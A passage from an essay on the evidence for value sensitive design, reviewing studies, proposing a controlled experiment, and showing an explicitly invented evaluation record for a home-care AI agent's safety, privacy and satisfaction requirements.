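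Winkler and Spiekermann examined how researchers carried out their projects but did not assess whether the resulting products made people better off. They call for best practices that researchers have evaluated for long-term effects. Spiekermann also developed value-based engineering, an alternative to VSD, and this may have influenced the review. However, readers can check most of its counts because it lists all 17 projects.

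Later reviews have not filled the gap. Gerdes and Frandsen (2023), in *A systematic review of almost three decades of value sensitive design*, also examined method, looking at how studies up to 2023 had handled technical investigations. *Exploring ethical values in software systems* (2025) still lists resolving value conflicts and putting values into operation among the field's needs. Van de Poel (2024) finds few good examples of projects that designed for several values from start to finish and then systematically evaluated the result.

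The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a study of planning. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) compared two ways of planning the three products from their test of moral theories. One was product roadmapping, a common business method in which a team plans features around technology, customers and competitors. The other used the moral theories. Participants produced more than three times as many ideas about values with the theories as with roadmapping. Those ideas were more original and covered a wider range of values, and participants foresaw harms to more groups of people.

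The study is good evidence that asking people about ethics makes them think about it. It's weaker evidence that asking leads to better products, because the study measured ideas and not finished systems. A team with three times as many ideas has more to sort through and might still build the same thing. The study also didn't test VSD itself, because VSD doesn't prescribe those three theories.

*Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* describes a study in which Haiyi Zhu and her collaborators adapted VSD to the design of an algorithm. The community found the algorithm acceptable and helpful, but the researchers discovered shortcomings they had not anticipated. This suggests that even a system designed carefully with stakeholders needs to be watched in use. The study can't show what another method would have achieved.

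VSD is also hard to test because it can involve many different activities. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* notes that VSD draws on methods from anthropology, psychology, philosophy and software engineering, and that teams can repeat its investigations at any point. Two teams could both claim to use VSD while doing almost nothing in common, so researchers would have to specify which version they were testing.

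A fair experiment might give 20 teams the same budget and the same brief for a home-care agent. Half the teams, chosen at random, would use a specified version of VSD, and the others would spend the same number of hours on ordinary user research. Without equal hours, VSD might appear to work only because those teams talked to people for longer. Clients, relatives and nurses who had not worked with any of the teams would choose which outcomes to measure. Assessors who did not know which method each team had used would measure those outcomes after the agents had been used in real homes for six months.

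A test of VSD needs several teams using each method. If one VSD team and one ordinary team each supplied 1,000 homes, researchers could measure the difference between the two products precisely, but they couldn't tell whether it came from the method or from one team having better engineers. An experiment with 20 teams would be expensive, which is probably why nobody seems to have run one.

### A record that a reviewer can check

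A company that can't prove its method works can still show what it did and what it found for a particular product. The one-page record below summarises the fuller documentation that a standard such as IEEE 7000 requires. It covers the trial in 30 homes, which is invented, as are all the figures.

| | Safety | Privacy | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | Freedom from preventable harm caused by missed medicine | Information flows in line with the norms of each relationship | The client finds the agent useful and easy to live with |
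| **Requirement** | Someone who can help learns of an unconfirmed dose in time | The daughter can't identify a visitor from the agent's messages unless the client agrees | The agent makes at most two unrequested offers of help a day, and none during a visit |
| **Indicator** | Share of unconfirmed doses for which someone acknowledges an alert within two and a half hours of the due time (more than 99%) | Share of conversations in which a reviewer can identify a visitor (less than 0.6%) | Share of offers within the limits (more than 99%), and share of staged difficulties in which the agent offers help (more than 80%) |
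| **Result** | 300 of 300 in staged tests and 60 of 60 in the trial. Requirement met, but clients missed 80 doses and had confirmed 60 of them | None in 500 test conversations or in 640 real ones. Requirement met | 1,188 of 1,194 offers (99.5%) and 52 of 60 staged difficulties (87%). Requirement met |
| **Remaining doubt** | False confirmations raise no alert. Nobody has compared these homes with homes that have no agent | Reviewers don't know the visitors' habits, so a daughter may infer more than they can | Two clients covered the speaker, and nobody has yet asked them why |
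| **Owner** | Head of clinical safety | Head of the messaging team | Head of interaction design |

The record should also give the version of the agent, the settings in each home and the dates of the trial. A new language model can change the agent's behaviour even if the company changes nothing else, so after such an update the team would need to repeat the tests before using the privacy result as evidence.

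A reviewer who doesn't report to any of the owners should be able to check each entry. For safety, she could pick ten of the 60 acknowledged alerts and call the people who supposedly acknowledged them. For privacy, she could have someone who knows a few of the families read a sample of the 640 conversations. She should also compare the record with the previous one. If a doubt no longer appears, its owner should be able to show her the evidence that resolved it.

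The figures in the safety column of this example meet the requirement, but the head of clinical safety shouldn't approve a wider release yet. The pill counts show that the agent misses most of the doses it is meant to catch. The team needs a better way to tell whether a client has taken her pill, and a new indicator to go with it.
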